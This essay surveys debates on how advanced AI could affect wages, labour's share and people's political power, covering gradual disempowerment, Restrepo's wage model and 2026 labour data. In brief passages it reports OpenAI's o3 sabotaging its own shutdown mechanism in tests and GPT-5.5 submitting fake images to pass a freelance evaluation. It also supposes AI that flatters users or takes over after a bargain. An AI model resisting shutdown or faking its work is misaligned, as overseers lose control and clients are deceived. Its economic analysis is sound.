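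On this view, a gradual loss of power by everyone either turns into a concentration of power among a few people or depends on misaligned AI. The reply accepts that everyone could lose power even if developers had solved alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied in the comments that leaders might lose power knowingly. A ruler might accept a bargain that brings a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI system takes over. Rulers who refused such bargains could lose to those who accepted. Another co-author pointed out that leaders regularly listen to bad advisers today, so good advice from AI might not save them.

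Kulveit gives the best available explanation of how people could lose power without a machine revolt, because it doesn't require foolish leaders or disobedient machines. The outcome depends on whom the machines obey. If a government's AI systems obey the president personally, the president can become a dictator, and officials and citizens would fight the change. If the systems obey the institution, they will follow its rules and interests even when the president disagrees. As they take over more of the work, the president may do little except sign what they produce. Kulveit compares this to Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how the government spends it.

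The comparison with the British monarchy shows that a ruler can keep formal power while losing real power, but it has two weaknesses. British kings resisted the loss. Another commenter notes that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament. The kings' power also went to people who wanted it, whereas an AI system could faithfully follow an institution's rules without wanting anything.

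*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also discusses why leaders who saw this coming might not simply change the systems' goals. One possible reason is that the law would stop them. A country that feared dictatorship would sensibly forbid its president to rewrite the goals of the army's AI systems. That rule would make concentration of power less likely, but it would also make it harder for anyone to take control back from the army. Much would depend on whether legislatures and courts, acting together, could still change the goals.

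Competition could weaken leaders too, if keeping control is expensive. Suppose two companies start with equal wealth. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 10% a year. The other pays people to check the decisions and grows by 8%. After 50 years, the second company has about 29% of their combined wealth, and after 100 years about 14%.

However, control may not cost money every year. According to the reply, an owner could let an obedient AI system make as much money as possible without supervision and decide later how to spend it. If the careful company paid a tenth of its starting capital to make its AI trustworthy and then grew at 10% like its rival, it would keep about 47% of the combined wealth indefinitely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can pay for trustworthy AI once or must keep paying. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects severe trade-offs between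 safety and performance, which would lead competing companies to leave known safety methods unused.

The reply also describes a scenario in which everyone loses power even though developers know how to make AI truthful. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and AI companies find that truthful systems embarrass them, so they stop offering truthful AI on some subjects. Eventually their own staff believe the flattering version, and nobody warns the leaders. The reply presents this story as coherent but unlikely to go so far. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its work, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to keep truthful systems for themselves.

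### Whether people could recover their influence

Slow change would give people time to respond, and the reply suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is clearer. Waiting is reasonable only if people will still be able to act then. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the loss of that ability part of its definition of permanent disempowerment. It represents human influence as a number from 0, for none, to 1, for strong and effective influence. People are permanently disempowered only if the number is low and they have permanently lost every realistic means of raising it.

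This notation describes an outcome without predicting that it will happen. The paper also sketches how people might get there by gradually delegating decisions, but says that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. Its scale doesn't show how influence is divided among people, so the same number could describe the society most people would want, where everyone has some say, or the one Drago and Laine fear, where fifty people decide everything.

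*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The longer the process takes, the more chances a war, a financial crisis or a political backlash has to interrupt it. An interruption would help only if people could still do the work themselves. A tax office that kept a few hundred trained officials could take collection back from its AI systems, but one that had dismissed them all might have to leave the systems running. Those officials would cost money every year and bring no visible benefit until they were needed, so a government under pressure to save money would be tempted to let them go.

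## The view that people keep their position or gain from automation

People would find it easier to keep the skills for work such as running a tax office if AI took over that work across decades rather than years. Some writers expect this slower pace. They see AI as a tool that will spread gradually under human direction, so they expect employers to go on needing people. Thinkers in an older tradition, from Karl Marx to present-day campaigners for a basic income, accept that machines could do most of the necessary work and see this as a chance for people to stop depending on employers.

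### A tool that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI to electricity. They expect change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but they call AI "normal" because they think it will reach the economy through the same slow steps as earlier inventions. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws eventually change to suit them.

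The last step in adopting a new technology, reorganising work around it, takes the longest. The first factory owners to try electric generators put them where the steam engine had stood, and gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners had to lay out their factories around the assembly line and change how they hired and trained people. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan predicted a similar reorganisation of office work over a couple of decades, and said it had barely started even in software.

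Unreliable agents also slow automation. If an agent gets 70% of invoices right and always fails on the same kinds, a firm can give it the other kinds and leave it unsupervised. If another agent is equally accurate but could fail on any invoice, somebody has to check them all. Most tests give both agents the same score. When Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately in models released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

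Kapoor and Narayanan also question premise 1. They argue that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses most of its market value, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Because the definition of AGI depends on which work is valuable, what counts as AGI keeps changing. Narayanan compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

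People can keep their position or gain from automation only if they can find new tasks faster than AI learns them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that they can't. He writes in *Import AI 464* (2026) that AI's economically useful abilities are growing faster than people's comparative advantages over it.

### What has happened to software engineers

Software is the best early test, because coding agents are highly capable and companies adopted them quickly. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, published in June 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan find little sign of mass replacement. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May only one, the coffee company Nespresso, had said yes, and its layoffs covered 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies answer for themselves and may prefer not to name AI, but several executives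 who cut jobs this year had readily credited it in public.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that writing code was never most of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, test the result and take responsibility for it. If coding takes 10 days of a 30-day project, an agent that codes instantly still leaves 20 days of work, so a team can finish at most one and a half times as many projects. This fits a study of 100,000 developers in which agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%.

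Federal Reserve economists found that software employment is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. If that gap lasted ten years, the profession would be about a quarter smaller than it would have been without AI.

Narayanan's historical examples are mixed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, and there are now more of them. The number of bank tellers also grew after cash machines arrived, because banks could afford to open more branches. But customers later moved to banking by phone, and the number of American tellers has fallen substantially since about 2010, so a job that survives the automation of its main task can still disappear when customers stop needing the service around it.

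### Which predictions still stand

As of the end of 2026, the prediction of slow economic change has held up best. Epoch AI's recent trial, in which no model met the standard for Epoch's own staff, is consistent with that prediction.

In a 2025 guide to their view in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result casts doubt on the prediction, although giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's interests.

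The slow view is about how fast institutions change, so a failed prediction about persuasion would not refute it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement (building its own better successors). Their view may be tested soon, since OpenAI's agents already carry out well-defined research tasks. Narayanan argues that even a sudden advance in the laboratory would face limits outside it, such as the 10 to 15 years that clinical trials often take.

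Their least secure prediction is that people will stay in charge. The 2025 guide says controlling AI without first aligning its goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism also give reason for doubt.

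Kapoor and Narayanan describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription. Narayanan thinks a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be catastrophic for democracy even if the AI were aligned, and wants policy to prevent it. Kulveit has a similar worry about people gradually losing influence, but Narayanan is more confident that laws and professional norms can hold when each company has a commercial reason to delegate more.

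### Who decides what machines are for

Slow change doesn't guarantee that workers will share the gains. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson criticise the idea of a "productivity bandwagon", in which better technology automatically raises wages. Johnson explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* that deliberate decisions have affected who won and who lost throughout history.

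Higher productivity sometimes leads employers to hire more workers and raise wages. If a better oven lets each baker make 300 loaves a day instead of 200, a bakery has reason to hire another baker and to pay more to get one. But if an automatic line makes 3,000 loaves a day with one attendant, a second attendant would add nothing, even though output per worker is far higher.

Acemoglu also warns of "so-so automation", which replaces workers without raising productivity much. If a supermarket replaces a $15-an-hour cashier with a checkout machine costing $14 an hour, it saves $1 an hour and the cashier loses $15 an hour in wages. According to Markus Academy's (2023) notes on a talk by Acemoglu, he proposes that developers should aim for machines that make people more useful, as the computer mouse did, and that society needs stronger unions, civic organisations and regulation to push them to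 do so. Acemoglu and Johnson's example to follow is the three decades after the Second World War, when American growth was fast and widely shared.

A review from the Independent Institute objects that special interests can capture the policies meant to steer technology, and that officials can't foresee which inventions will help workers. The objection is fair, though companies that stand to profit from replacing workers also steer technology.

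Acemoglu and Johnson's warning about the direction of AI still applies at the end of 2026, because developers are competing to build agents that finish tasks without help. Acemoglu's further claim that this direction would bring no productivity gains already looks too strong, since 30% more software releases is a gain. The remedies also have a time limit. A union's main threat is to stop work, so it has to win its demands before machines can do that work.

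### Marx and Keynes on the end of necessary work

In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks written in 1857 and 1858, Marx described a future in which production hardly needs workers. The worker steps to the side of the production process and becomes its watchman and regulator, much like Narayanan's crane operator. Wealth then depends less on hours of labour than on science and its application. Marx saw a contradiction in this, because capitalists keep cutting the labour that goes into each product while labour remains their source of profit. He argued that once direct labour was no longer the main source of wealth, labour time could no longer be its measure, and people could spend the time they saved on art, science and their own development.

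Marx did not expect workers to gain from automation automatically. He thought employers would turn the saved time into more profit unless workers took control of the surplus. In his account, workers still watch over the machines, so they can strike. If AI does that job too, workers will lose the role in production that gave them the power to take control.

John Maynard Keynes imagined a similar future without a revolution. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that people might share the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a 15-hour week. Keynes thought "technological unemployment" was temporary and worried more that people would not know what to do with their freedom.

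Incomes per head in Britain and the United States have risen within the range Keynes predicted, but most full-time employees still work more than twice the 15 hours a week he expected. He also said little about who would own the new wealth. A 15-hour week is liberating only for people who can live on the pay, which may be very low if machines do the work better.

### Income without an employer

A basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, would give people money whether or not they work. It could also strengthen workers' bargaining position while there are still jobs. A warehouse packer who gets $1,500 a month in basic income can afford to refuse a dangerous shift.

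O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that if AGI caused mass unemployment, a basic income and a wealth tax would be necessary to limit inequality and sustain demand for what AI produces. The argument about demand is weaker than the one about inequality, since in Korinek's model an economy can run without human customers. O'Neill and colleagues also propose treating AI as a commons, a resource that people own and govern together, and favour tools that extend people's abilities over agents that act alone.

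Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, in recent decades often between $1,000 and $2,000. The state has no income tax, so it depends less than most governments on what its residents earn, yet it has kept paying them. But in 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could vote throughout this period, and their vote protected the dividend's existence better than its size.

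Giving people shares would make such cuts harder, but people can sell shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for stakes in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership of the most valuable companies soon became concentrated. The restricted property rights in Korinek's human reservation are meant to prevent such sales.

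### A key to a share of compute

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to distribute power as well as money. They suggest that governments consider a tax on AI services, with rebates, but point out that a later government could withhold the money. So they also propose that the state give each person a unique key to a portion of the country's compute, so that only that person could activate that portion or lease it to others. People could then withhold compute much as workers now withhold labour.

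In a country with 50 million adults and five million AI chips, each adult's key would control a tenth of a chip. A company that needed a million chips would have to lease them from ten million people. If the government cancelled elections and half the adults switched off their keys, half of the country's AI capacity would stop. People who received only a basic income could not shut down AI capacity in this way.

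However, a key is less secure than a skill, because nobody can use a striking nurse's training without the nurse, while a data centre's operator might bypass the locks or install chips without locks elsewhere. Companies could also rent compute abroad. People who lived on the rent from their keys could not withhold the keys for long, just as workers without savings cannot afford a long strike. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal would still make it harder to take people's share away quietly, because the government would have to break into or replace millions of locks instead of amending a budget.

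### Why anyone would keep paying

All these schemes face the objection that owners and governments who no longer need workers have little reason to fund them. Carvalho's argument that European elites shared their wealth partly because they feared strikes strengthens this objection.

One reply is that people should secure their shares while they still have leverage. Governments still need taxes on wages, and companies still lose money when their staff walk out, so workers can demand a stake now, in a form that is hard to cancel later. *Position* makes this argument for its proposed tax on AI use.

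The reply is good, but it depends on a credible commitment, meaning a promise that the other side has reason to believe will be kept. Writing the shares into a constitution would help. Giving them to everyone would also help, because the judges, officials and soldiers who would have to carry out a cancellation would lose their own shares. That protection would weaken if AI systems took over those jobs.

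People would also need to claim their shares while most of them were still employed and felt little urgency. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the pace of change, workers could have decades of leverage left, but they may not notice it shrinking. In the research they cite, AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, with few dismissals. A company that loses 5% of its staff each year and replaces none of them will be 40% smaller after ten years without having dismissed anyone. Its employees would have no obvious moment to strike, and the young people it never hired would be unable to strike at all.

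## What happens to wages when machines can do all work

Workers' leverage depends partly on what an employer would have to pay to replace them. If AI could do every job, that cost would be the price of the compute needed to do the work. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) concludes that people would then still earn wages, and their total pay could be higher than in a world without AI, but labour's share of income would shrink towards zero.

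### From compute to wages

Restrepo starts from two premises. One is AGI, which in this model means that some finite amount of compute, however large, can do any kind of work. The other is that the world's compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, the energy that robots use counts as part of compute. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

work done = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute that firms assign to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. If it takes 50 chips to match one power-line repairer, 10 repairers and 200 chips do the work of 14 repairers.

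Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work also keeps growing or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The economy can grow indefinitely while the amount and value of supplementary work stay within bounds. Crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics may be too.

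Under these premises, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI systems did everything except repair power lines. A fixed number of repairers would have to serve an ever larger economy, so either growth would stop or the price of a repair would rise without limit. Long before either happened, a repair would cost more than the compute needed to do it, and power companies would switch to machines. The same reasoning doesn't apply to pottery, because the economy can grow while the number of pots stays the same.

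Once compute can do all the essential work, a worker is worth the compute she saves. A repairer who does the work of 50 chips frees those chips for something else. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skill, output Y is

Y = A × (Q + cH)

where Q is now the economy's total compute, H is the number of people, c is the compute needed to replace one person, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. In a competitive market, each person earns A × c. Before AGI, more machines generally made each worker more valuable, because machines needed people to work with them. In this equation, an extra chip adds to output but leaves the wage where it was.

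Labour's share of income is therefore cH/(Q + cH). Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At 10^17 each, ten billion people amount to 10^27 operations per second of human compute. The share then depends on how much machine compute there is:

| Machine compute (operations per second) | Labour's share of income, at most |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | over 99.99% |
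| 10^27 | 50% |
| 10^28 | 9% |
| 10^30 | 0.1% |

The first row is Restrepo's figure for the world's current computing capacity, based on a 2023 estimate. At that level the formula puts no real limit on labour's share. If compute doubled every year, machines would match the human total after about 20 years and reach 10^30 after about 30. Restrepo also cites a long-run estimate of 10^54, at which labour's share would be negligible.

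The brain's computing power is only a rough stand-in for c, the compute needed to do a person's job. If software could do a typical job with a thousandth of the brain's computing power, the human total would be 10^24, and labour's share would fall to 0.1% about ten years sooner.

### The cap in dollars an hour

The average private-sector employee in the United States earned $38.10 an hour in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Suppose an insurance adjuster earns that much, and an AI system needs 20 chips to do the same work. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the system costs $60 an hour and the insurer keeps the adjuster. If better software lets the system run on four chips, it costs $12 an hour, and no insurer has reason to pay an adjuster more than that.

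The cap can also rise. If drug companies bid the rent of a chip up to $10, the four chips cost $40, and the adjuster can again earn $38.10. This is why wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model even though machines can do everything. A chip that handles insurance claims can't design drugs at the same time, so a person who handles claims frees chips for other valuable work.

People in supplementary work may earn less than the cap. Suppose so many potters compete for customers that they earn $9 an hour, while the compute to replace one would cost $12. Nobody would automate pottery, but only because potters cost less than the compute. Restrepo raises the possibility that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, and adds that such jobs could offer people continuity without rising pay. Fortune (2026) reported the claim about automation as Restrepo's view rather than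 as a possibility.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage

Many economists would answer fears about AGI with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because time spent making one product can't be spent making another. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version in which AGIs are to people as people are to ants. Even then, an AGI would have better uses for its time than some of the work people could do for it, so both might still gain from trade.

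Restrepo's slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, use a Ricardo-style example with bread and wine to show what goes wrong. Suppose 100 people live on meals of one loaf and one bottle, and each person can make either a loaf or a bottle in an hour. Without machines, they produce 50 meals an hour, or half a meal each. Then someone builds a machine that makes either 100 loaves or 20 bottles an hour. It is better than a person at both, but it gives up five loaves for every bottle, while a person gives up only one. People should therefore make the wine. If the machine bakes 100 loaves and the people make 100 bottles, output doubles to 100 meals an hour.

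With ten machines, this division of labour no longer makes sense, because if all ten baked bread there would be 1,000 loaves and still only 100 bottles. Most of the machines therefore make wine too, and a bottle now trades for five loaves, because a machine could bake five loaves in the time it takes to make one bottle. A person who makes one bottle an hour earns five-sixths of a meal. That is well above the half meal people had before, but it stays the same however many more machines arrive. Workers' share of all meals falls from a third with ten machines to about 0.5% with 1,000.

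Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to sell, but the machines' productivity determines its price. If better software let each machine make 100 bottles an hour instead of 20, a bottle would trade for one loaf, and the wage would fall back to half a meal.

The wage could not fall further in this example, because people could always ignore the machines and trade with each other. Restrepo uses the same reasoning to prove that AGI can't push total wages below their level in an economy without it. If AGI did, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce more there.

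The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. But people who want to leave the machine economy also need land for wheat and vines, and they may have to outbid AI companies for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but argues that people's combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, since people own the land. As on Korinek's island, that increase would be little help to someone who owns no land.

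### Sudden and gradual losses

Some workers can also suffer large losses that don't show up in total wages. How sharp these losses are depends on whether compute or software limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each job only when they have enough chips to make it worthwhile, so pay in that job declines gradually and workers have time to move. If compute is plentiful, firms automate a job as soon as someone writes software that can do it. Suppose a tax adviser earns $90 an hour because only people can judge certain cases. When software can judge them for the equivalent of $15 an hour, her pay drops to $15 at once unless she has other work to move to. People whose tasks software still can't do can earn large temporary premiums.

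### Whether human work runs out

Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) also considers what happens if machines can never do some tasks. Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by the compute a machine would need. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises exponentially.

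If the complexity of human tasks is bounded, machines will eventually be able to do even the hardest one, and automation will be complete. Korinek and Suh think a bound is plausible because the brain's computing power is finite. If complexity is unbounded, there will always be harder work for people to do. That might be because machines have limits, or because society reserves some jobs for people.

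Automation raises wages by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, where the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do roughly 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91%. Wages can therefore collapse while people are still indispensable for some tasks, because too many workers are competing to do them.

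Investment works against this. More machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer by comparison, so wages depend on a race between automation and the building of new capital. If complexity is unbounded, the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations imply these long-run results:

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
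| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| more than 18% | wages collapse and stay flat |

Faster automation benefits workers up to a rate of 9%, but beyond that, investment can't keep up with automation. The exact figures depend on assumptions about saving and productivity, but the general pattern is more robust. Even an endless supply of human tasks protects wages only if machines take over those tasks slowly enough.

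If the complexity of tasks is bounded, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a mixed case, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages again collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce again.

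Land and minerals make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even at the slow 1% rate of automation, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. A government could protect wages by slowing automation or by reserving work such as judging and preaching for people. But the lost output would grow over time, until the economy was giving up almost everything it could have produced.

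Workers fare better in both models if AI also does scientific research. In Restrepo's equations, if compute grows by 20% a year and technology improves by 10% as a result, output grows by 30% a year and wages by 10%, so workers keep getting richer even as their share of income vanishes. Korinek and Suh find that automated research could make growth accelerate without limit, because a richer economy builds more machines, which speed up research further. Restrepo finds that it need not, but he takes the growth of compute as given, which rules out that feedback.

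### What Restrepo's discussants dispute

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo's proof compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all, but today's workers already benefit from computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no machines, which agrees with Restrepo. But workers in the simulations start with a good deal of capital, and the parameters imply that their wage falls by about 64% from that starting point. Workers could therefore be better off than their pre-industrial ancestors but much worse off than they are now.

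Thompson and colleagues also question whether owners of AI, who might have overwhelming political power, would pay workers what their work is worth. Restrepo's wage formula is based on the assumption that they would, because employers compete for workers.

Another objection concerns work in which being human is part of the product. Thompson and colleagues argue that compute cannot replace an athlete because spectators care about human effort. They also point out that as people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education, entertainment and the like, a shift that Restrepo's model leaves out. If people insisted on human nurses, teachers and performers, demand for labour could hold up better than Restrepo expects. Restrepo replies in his slides that sport and art have to compete with AI-made entertainment, and that even an art form everyone valued without limit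 would make only a few performers rich. This reply is convincing for footballers but less so for nurses, because a country needs far more nurses.

Compute may also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. The price of a microprocessor of given quality fell by 48% a year in the decade to 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms can make up for this, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But Thompson and colleagues expect algorithms to reach limits too. They cite a study of computer vision which found that employing people would stay cheaper for decades in many tasks machines could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

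One of their examples is now out of date. They used the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 to show how much compute some abilities might need, because the best AI had scored 16% on it and the average person 62%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test. Some abilities may still need a lot of compute, but predictions about which ones will be slow to automate have often been wrong.

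### How much paid work AI can complete

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. US export controls interrupted that evaluation after 218 projects, but even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the next model's 8.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

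The projects were worth about $600 each and took professionals 29 hours on average, or roughly $21 an hour. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, or at most about $5 per hour of human work. For the projects it can do, the wage cap is already far below what freelancers charge. But a client who gave it every project and used the whole budget each time would spend about $930 for each acceptable result, more than a freelancer would charge. As Narayanan's point about reliability suggests, the cap limits wages only if the agent's failures are predictable or rare.

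Checking the work is also expensive. AI judges tested by the Center for AI Safety overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model. Longer tasks are harder for AI in programming, but this pattern did not hold across the index's projects, so METR's time horizon may be a poor guide to AI's performance in design or video work.

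Freelancers are already seeing some of the effects Restrepo's model would predict. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of more than two million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, ratings and work history became worse predictors of who got hired, and their hourly rate became a better one. Clients have less reason to pay extra for a competent freelancer if AI can do the work well enough and cheaply.

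New work may partly offset the losses. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that finding, but the result is compatible with Siddiq and Zhang's because the two studies look at different kinds of project.

### Employment and the labour share in 2026

National employment figures don't yet show machines displacing workers. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were running out of people to hire. However, hourly wages rose only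 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of workers. Investment in AI is creating some jobs, particularly in manufacturing. National totals can hide losses among particular groups, such as young workers.

The labour share looks more alarming. American workers received 52.7% of business output outside farming in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour rose 2.4% over the year, while hourly pay and benefits rose 0.7% after inflation. By a measure covering the whole economy, workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half.

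Most of the decline in US workers' share of income came before language models could do useful work. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the business-sector share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The economist Gregory Daco argues that the recent productivity gains also predate AI, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but a quarter or two of data can't separate its effect from a decline that began decades ago.

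### Observations that would decide between the models

Pay after inflation is a better guide to which model is right than the labour share, which falls both in Restrepo's economy, where total wages can rise, and in Korinek and Suh's bounded case, where they collapse. If real pay kept rising for most workers while the labour share shrank, that would support Restrepo's more hopeful result.

Restrepo's wage cap will be easiest to test in an occupation that AI can do completely and reliably. Pay there should move with the cost of the compute needed to do the work, falling when the software needs fewer chips and rising when chips become scarce. If translators still earned several times the cost of equally good AI translation after some years, something outside the model, such as the law or customers' preference for people, would have to be keeping their pay up.

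Repeated tests on the same paid work could help show whether human tasks run out. In the Remote Labor Index, the share of projects beyond the best agent fell from 97.5% to 83.9% in about eight months, equivalent to 20% a year. Some work will always be left if that share keeps shrinking by a similar proportion, as in the unbounded case, but the bounded case is more likely if it falls all the way to zero. Two results aren't enough to tell which path the share is following. The 20% rate is slightly above the 18% at which wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but the comparison is loose, since freelance projects are a small part of the economy and firms are slow to adopt what agents can do.

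Wages for work that AI can't yet do, such as nursing or electrical repair, would show whether investment is keeping up with automation. If it is, these wages should rise quickly. If they fall while companies are building data centres at record speed, displaced workers are probably crowding into the jobs that remain. If rents to the owners of land, energy and minerals took a growing share of income while pay fell, Korinek and Suh's fixed-resource case would fit best, and even an endless supply of work that only people can do would not protect wages.

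## Whether political power depends on being needed for work

If wages fell while the owners of land, energy and compute grew richer, most people would depend on the government to share the gains. How willing it was to do so would depend partly on what people could do if it refused. Workers have three kinds of leverage over governments and the rich: they can withhold their labour, they pay taxes, and they serve in armies or resist them. AI could weaken all three, but through different machines and perhaps decades apart.

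### What automation would take away

Workers lose the leverage of a strike as soon as their jobs are automated, because a strike then costs the employer nothing. People keep their leverage as taxpayers for as long as the government needs revenue that it can get only from them. Suppose a government raises $60 billion of its $100 billion budget by taxing wages. If AI replaces the workers, the government has to raise that $60 billion from the owners of AI and will worry more about what those owners want. People who live on a basic income may still pay sales tax, but that only returns some of the money the government gave them. People who own land or shares would still have something the government could tax.

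The power people have because rulers need soldiers depends less on ordinary work. Rulers have needed soldiers to win wars and to obey if told to fire on a crowd. Software that replaces accountants doesn't change this, but armed drones and automated surveillance might. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on automation and democracy, von Knebel (2026) expects drones to reduce governments' reliance on soldiers without replacing them entirely in the near term. The political scientist Boix writes that AI seems to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people. Private guns are a poor substitute for soldiers who refuse orders. Von Knebel notes that Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people but still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Cheap autonomous weapons could give citizens more power to resist, though terrorists could use them too.

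Being needed for work is also not enough to give people political power. Foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce, but they can't vote, and the government can deport them. Enslaved people had little power even though many societies depended on their work. Work gives people power only if they can refuse to do it, which usually takes legal rights or organisation as well as an employer who needs them.

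### Why elites gave away votes

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled most Western parliaments gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich did this to prevent revolution, and that promising future payments instead would not have been enough because the poor had no reason to trust the promise.

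Suppose each farm labourer lives on £10 a year and the landowners could afford to give each of them another £5. A revolution would leave each labourer with £13 a year, because the fighting would destroy some of the country's wealth. This year the labourers are organised and angry, so the landowners offer the £5. But if a revolt is possible only one year in ten, the landowners will pay only in those years, and the labourers will average £10.50 a year. They would do better to revolt while they can. If they get the vote instead, they can award themselves the £5 every year, which gives them £15 a year, more than they would have after a revolution.

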